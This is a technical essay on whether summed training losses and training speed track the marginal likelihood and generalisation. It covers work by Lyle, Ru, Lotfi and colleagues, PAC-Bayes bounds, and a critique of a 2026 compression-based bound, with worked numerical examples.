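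For the uniform-prior coin and the sequence HHTH, L is −3.92 nats and the log marginal likelihood is −3.00. The four tosses contribute 0.31, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.07 nats to the gap between them. The tail contributes most because it changes the posterior most.

A vague prior lowers L far more than it lowers the log marginal likelihood. In the earlier example of two priors for a normal mean, a draw from the prior with t = 100 is typically about 100 units from the data, so the first observation lowers L by about 5,000 nats on average. The exact first term lowers the log marginal likelihood by only a few nats. The narrow prior's lead would therefore be about 5,000 nats under L, instead of 4.10. Averaging the probabilities from several draws before taking the logarithm reduces this error.

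In linear regression, under suitable assumptions about the noise, the analyst can sample from the posterior by drawing starting weights from the prior and running gradient descent to convergence on the observations so far. The loss on the next observation, recorded before training on it, then estimates one term of L. The same method works for infinitely wide neural networks with a suitable training procedure.

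### Experiments with summed losses

Lyle and colleagues first checked whether L ranks linear models in the same order as the marginal likelihood. In one task, 15 features each equalled the target plus noise, any further features were pure noise, and the models used between 5 and 30 features. The exact marginal likelihood and all the estimates were highest for the model with 15 features. The marginal likelihood and L were also highest for the same model in two other tasks, choosing a prior variance and choosing features for telling handwritten zeros from ones. These results support using L in place of the marginal likelihood, but they don't test whether either one predicts performance after training.

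They then trained fully connected and convolutional networks of various sizes on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes. Over ten runs, a network's summed training loss correlated strongly with its loss on test images. When they trained a linear combination of the networks, those with lower test loss received more weight. They call this evidence preliminary.

The sum of a neural network's training losses differs from a log marginal likelihood in two ways. Each loss is computed with a single setting of the weights instead of a posterior average. Training also passes through the data many times, so most of the losses come from examples the network has already seen. An early loss therefore measures performance after few updates, which is not the same as performance after training on few examples.

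In 2021 Lyle's co-author Binxin Ru and others used training losses to choose between network architectures. They suspected that losses from the first passes through the data were unstable and uninformative. The ICLR Blogposts article describes two remedies they used, which were to sum the losses from only the last few passes, or to multiply each loss by a weight that shrinks with its distance from the end of training. If the weight shrinks by a tenth with each pass back from the end, for example, a loss from ten passes before the end counts 35% as much as one from the last pass, and a loss from fifty passes before the end counts 0.5% as much.

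Both versions ranked architectures reliably after short training runs. Training-loss sums also matched the final test ranking better than early stopping or extrapolated learning curves. But both versions give the start of training little or no weight, so their success is not evidence for including early losses in the sum.

### A fast learner with a low total

Lotfi and colleagues gave a counterexample to the claim about training speed. Their models treat each observation as normal with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, and differ only in the prior for the mean. One model, with a prior mean of 2 and a prior variance of 0.07, fitted the data poorly. Another learned faster and fitted the data almost exactly as well as the model with the highest marginal likelihood. But on learning curves averaged over 100 orderings, the faster learner made a much worse first prediction, and its marginal likelihood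 was lower than the first model's.

The same thing happens with simple numbers. Suppose the true mean is 1. A confident model has Lotfi and colleagues' prior, with mean 2 and variance 0.07, and a vague model has the earlier prior, with mean 0 and t = 100. Both priors are centred one unit from the true mean. The table gives each model's expected excess log loss in nats.

| Observation | Vague model, this prediction | Confident model, this prediction | Vague model, total so far | Confident model, total so far |
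|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.11 | 0.47 | 4.11 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 4.45 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 5.26 | 3.00 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 6.06 | 5.92 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 6.41 | 6.85 |

The vague model predicts better on average from the second observation onwards, but its log marginal likelihood stays lower until about observation 57. After ten observations, the average difference in log marginal likelihood corresponds to odds of almost 10 to 1 in favour of the confident model, even though that model will probably predict the next observation less well.

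### Two meanings of training speed

Whether the vague model learns faster depends on how we measure speed. One measure is the number of observations a model needs to reach a given loss. To bring its expected excess loss below 0.1 nats, the vague model needs 5 observations and the confident model needs 19. The other is the area under the learning curve, which favours the confident model for the first 57 observations.

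The claim that faster models have a higher marginal likelihood is true by definition if training speed means the area, since the area is the log marginal likelihood, but then it gives no independent reason to expect a fast learner to perform well at the end. If training speed instead means the number of observations needed to reach a given loss, the claim can be false, as the counterexample shows. Lyle and colleagues define training speed as a number of data points, which is closer to the second meaning, but their mathematics is about the area.

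The number of observations needed also depends on the chosen loss limit. With a limit of 0.5 nats instead of 0.1, the confident model needs none and the vague model needs one.

Lotfi and colleagues suggest that the claim depends on the assumption that all models start with the same score. Image classifiers often nearly satisfy this assumption, because an untrained network tends to give the classes similar probabilities. With ten classes, its loss starts near ln 10, or 2.30 nats. This may be why the Fashion-MNIST results fitted the claim so well.

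Even when two models start with the same loss, the two measures of speed can disagree. Suppose one network has a loss of 2.3 nats for the first 100 examples and 1.0 after that, while another stays at 2.3 for 300 examples and then drops to 0.8. The first reaches any loss between 1.0 and 2.3 sooner, but the second has the lower total loss after 1,600 examples. Between 300 and 1,600 examples, the second network predicts better but still has the higher total, which is the catch-up phenomenon again. The two measures are certain to agree only if one model's loss is at least as low as the other's throughout.

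### Early ranks among neural networks

In some comparisons, the same model leads throughout. Lyle and colleagues compared the infinitely wide versions of a convolutional and a fully connected network on handwritten digits. The convolutional model scored much higher from the start, and its terms improved as the data grew. Its structure suits images, which helped it whether it had seen few images or many.

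In other cases the ranking changes as the training set grows. Among the six architectures that Lotfi and colleagues trained on different amounts of CIFAR-10 data, GoogLeNet had higher test accuracy than ResNet-18 with small training sets and lower accuracy with large ones. (The main text lists DenseNet121 as the other fast learner and VGG19 as a slow one, but the appendix swaps them.) This shows that early ranks can mislead, but six architectures are too few to tell how often they do.

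Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), returned to the subject. Its abstract connects "a notion of training speed" with Bayesian model selection and presents related performance estimators for neural networks. The abstract does not address the counterexample or claim that faster learners always generalise better.

### What a good total guarantees

Even if training speed is an unreliable guide, a high enough marginal likelihood can limit a model's expected loss on new data, through the earlier PAC-Bayes bound from Germain and others. That bound requires a model and prior fixed in advance, independent observations from one source, and a log loss between fixed limits. The normal models above don't meet the last condition because their log loss has no upper limit. However, Germain and others derived versions of the bound for some unbounded losses.

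The bound applies to a single parameter value drawn at random from the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues object that people usually predict with the posterior average. For log loss the bound still holds, because the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual draws, but it may be loose. For example, if the posterior gives equal weight to coins with heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the next toss is a head, the average loss of the draws is 1.20 nats, while the loss of the averaged prediction is only 0.69.

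By contrast, a model with a poor log marginal likelihood can still generalise well. The negative log marginal likelihood is the average training loss of a posterior draw plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, and this divergence can be large even when the trained model is excellent.

The two-value coin shows this. With equal prior weights and a record of 360 heads and 40 tails, the 95% limit on expected loss was 0.61 nats. Now suppose the prior gives the 0.9 coin a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The model will typically predict tails for roughly the first 57 tosses, until the evidence from the tosses outweighs the prior. After 400 tosses, nearly all the posterior weight is on the 0.9 coin, as with equal prior weights.

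| Prior weight on the 0.9 coin | Log marginal likelihood | 95% limit on expected loss | Expected loss if the true chance of heads is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −130.7 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | −230.0 | 1.04 | 0.33 |

The poor early predictions lower the log marginal likelihood by about 99 nats, which raises the bound above 0.69 nats, the loss from guessing at even odds. They don't change the trained model's predictions. Lotfi and colleagues make the general point that a loose bound gives no information about generalisation.

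### A bound for trained networks

We can rarely compute a neural network's exact posterior, so Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, tried to derive a generalisation guarantee from ordinary training. They add up a network's log losses block by block, as Blier and Ollivier did, and subtract the final network's loss on the whole training set. The difference is the regret relative to the final network.

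Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured under the distribution of weights that the same training procedure would produce from different labels. The proof assumes that the trained network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could infer from the weights and inputs alone. They expect this to hold when the network nearly fits its training data and many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. The second condition seems unlikely for a large network with deterministic training, because changing one label changes the updates, so two sets of labels would rarely produce exactly the same millions of weights.

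Yang and colleagues then state two bounds on test error for a finite test set split at random from the same pool as the training set. One applies to the network that a deterministic procedure produces, and the other to the average error of the networks that a random procedure could produce. As printed, neither bound rules out any outcome.

With m training examples, n test examples and an expected regret of R bits, the first bound excludes a number of test errors only if its probability under a random split is below

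δ / (2K) × 2^(−2R/δ),

where K is the number of possible splits and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Every split has probability 1/K, so any outcome that can occur at all has at least that probability. The threshold is always lower, even when the regret is zero. With four training examples and two test examples, for instance, there are 15 splits. If two of the six predictions are wrong, the chance that both fall in the test set is 1/15. At 95% confidence the threshold is at most 1/600, so the bound allows every test prediction to be wrong.

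The second bound limits the divergence between the error rate on the training set and the rate on both sets together. This divergence can never exceed ln((m + n)/m), and the limit set by the bound is always at least (ln K)/m, which is at least as large, so the bound rules nothing out. Both bounds fail because their proofs spread prior weight over every possible split, and the resulting penalty for identifying the actual split is so large that it leaves no guarantee.

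The experiments still count as evidence. Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept those with training accuracy above 85%. Across these networks, regret per example had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss, compared with 0.84 for the best earlier measure they tested. They also report correlations of at least 0.9 for 99 networks on CIFAR-100.

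A small gap does not mean good performance, because a network can do equally badly on training and test data. The regret and the gap both subtract the final training loss, which tends to make them rise and fall together. If two networks had the same sequential loss and test loss, the one with the lower training loss would have the larger regret and the larger gap. On CIFAR-10, the last block held about 12% of the data, so part of the regret also comes from testing a nearly fully trained network on new examples. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the early losses were informative.

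### When early ranks persist

For a regular model, the expected log loss after k observations is roughly c + d/(2k), where c is the loss it approaches with unlimited data and d is its effective number of parameters. As k grows, differences in loss between models depend less on d and more on c. The early ranking persists if the model with fewer effective parameters also has the lower c. It also persists if the models have the same c, but their losses then differ little after many observations.

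The shape of the early curve can be more informative than its total. Suppose one model has c = 0 and d = 10, and another has c = 0.015 and d = 2. After 100 observations their losses are 0.050 and 0.025 nats, and after 200 they are 0.025 and 0.020, so the second model is ahead both times. Under this formula, twice the later loss minus the earlier one equals c, which is 0 for the first model and 0.015 for the second. An analyst could therefore predict from the two losses, but not from their sum, that the first model would move ahead, which it does after about 267 observations.

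This kind of extrapolation is sensitive to noise. If the two loss estimates have independent errors of equal size, the error in c is about 2.2 times as large. Neural networks may not follow the formula, so only experiments can show how well their early curves predict final performance.

A useful experiment would train many architectures to completion on increasingly large training sets and score them all on the same held-out examples. Researchers would first predict each model's final test loss from its late terms alone, then check whether adding the early terms made the predictions more accurate on data sets not used to build the prediction rule. If it did, the early terms should get some weight even when evaluating a model that stops learning before use.

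The experiment would have to include models with different starting predictions, because agreement among classifiers that all start near 2.30 nats might not extend to models with very different priors. It would also have to vary the number of examples and the number of passes separately. Lyle and Ru's results for neural networks concern progress during training, while Lotfi and colleagues' rankings concern the size of the training set, so both could be right.
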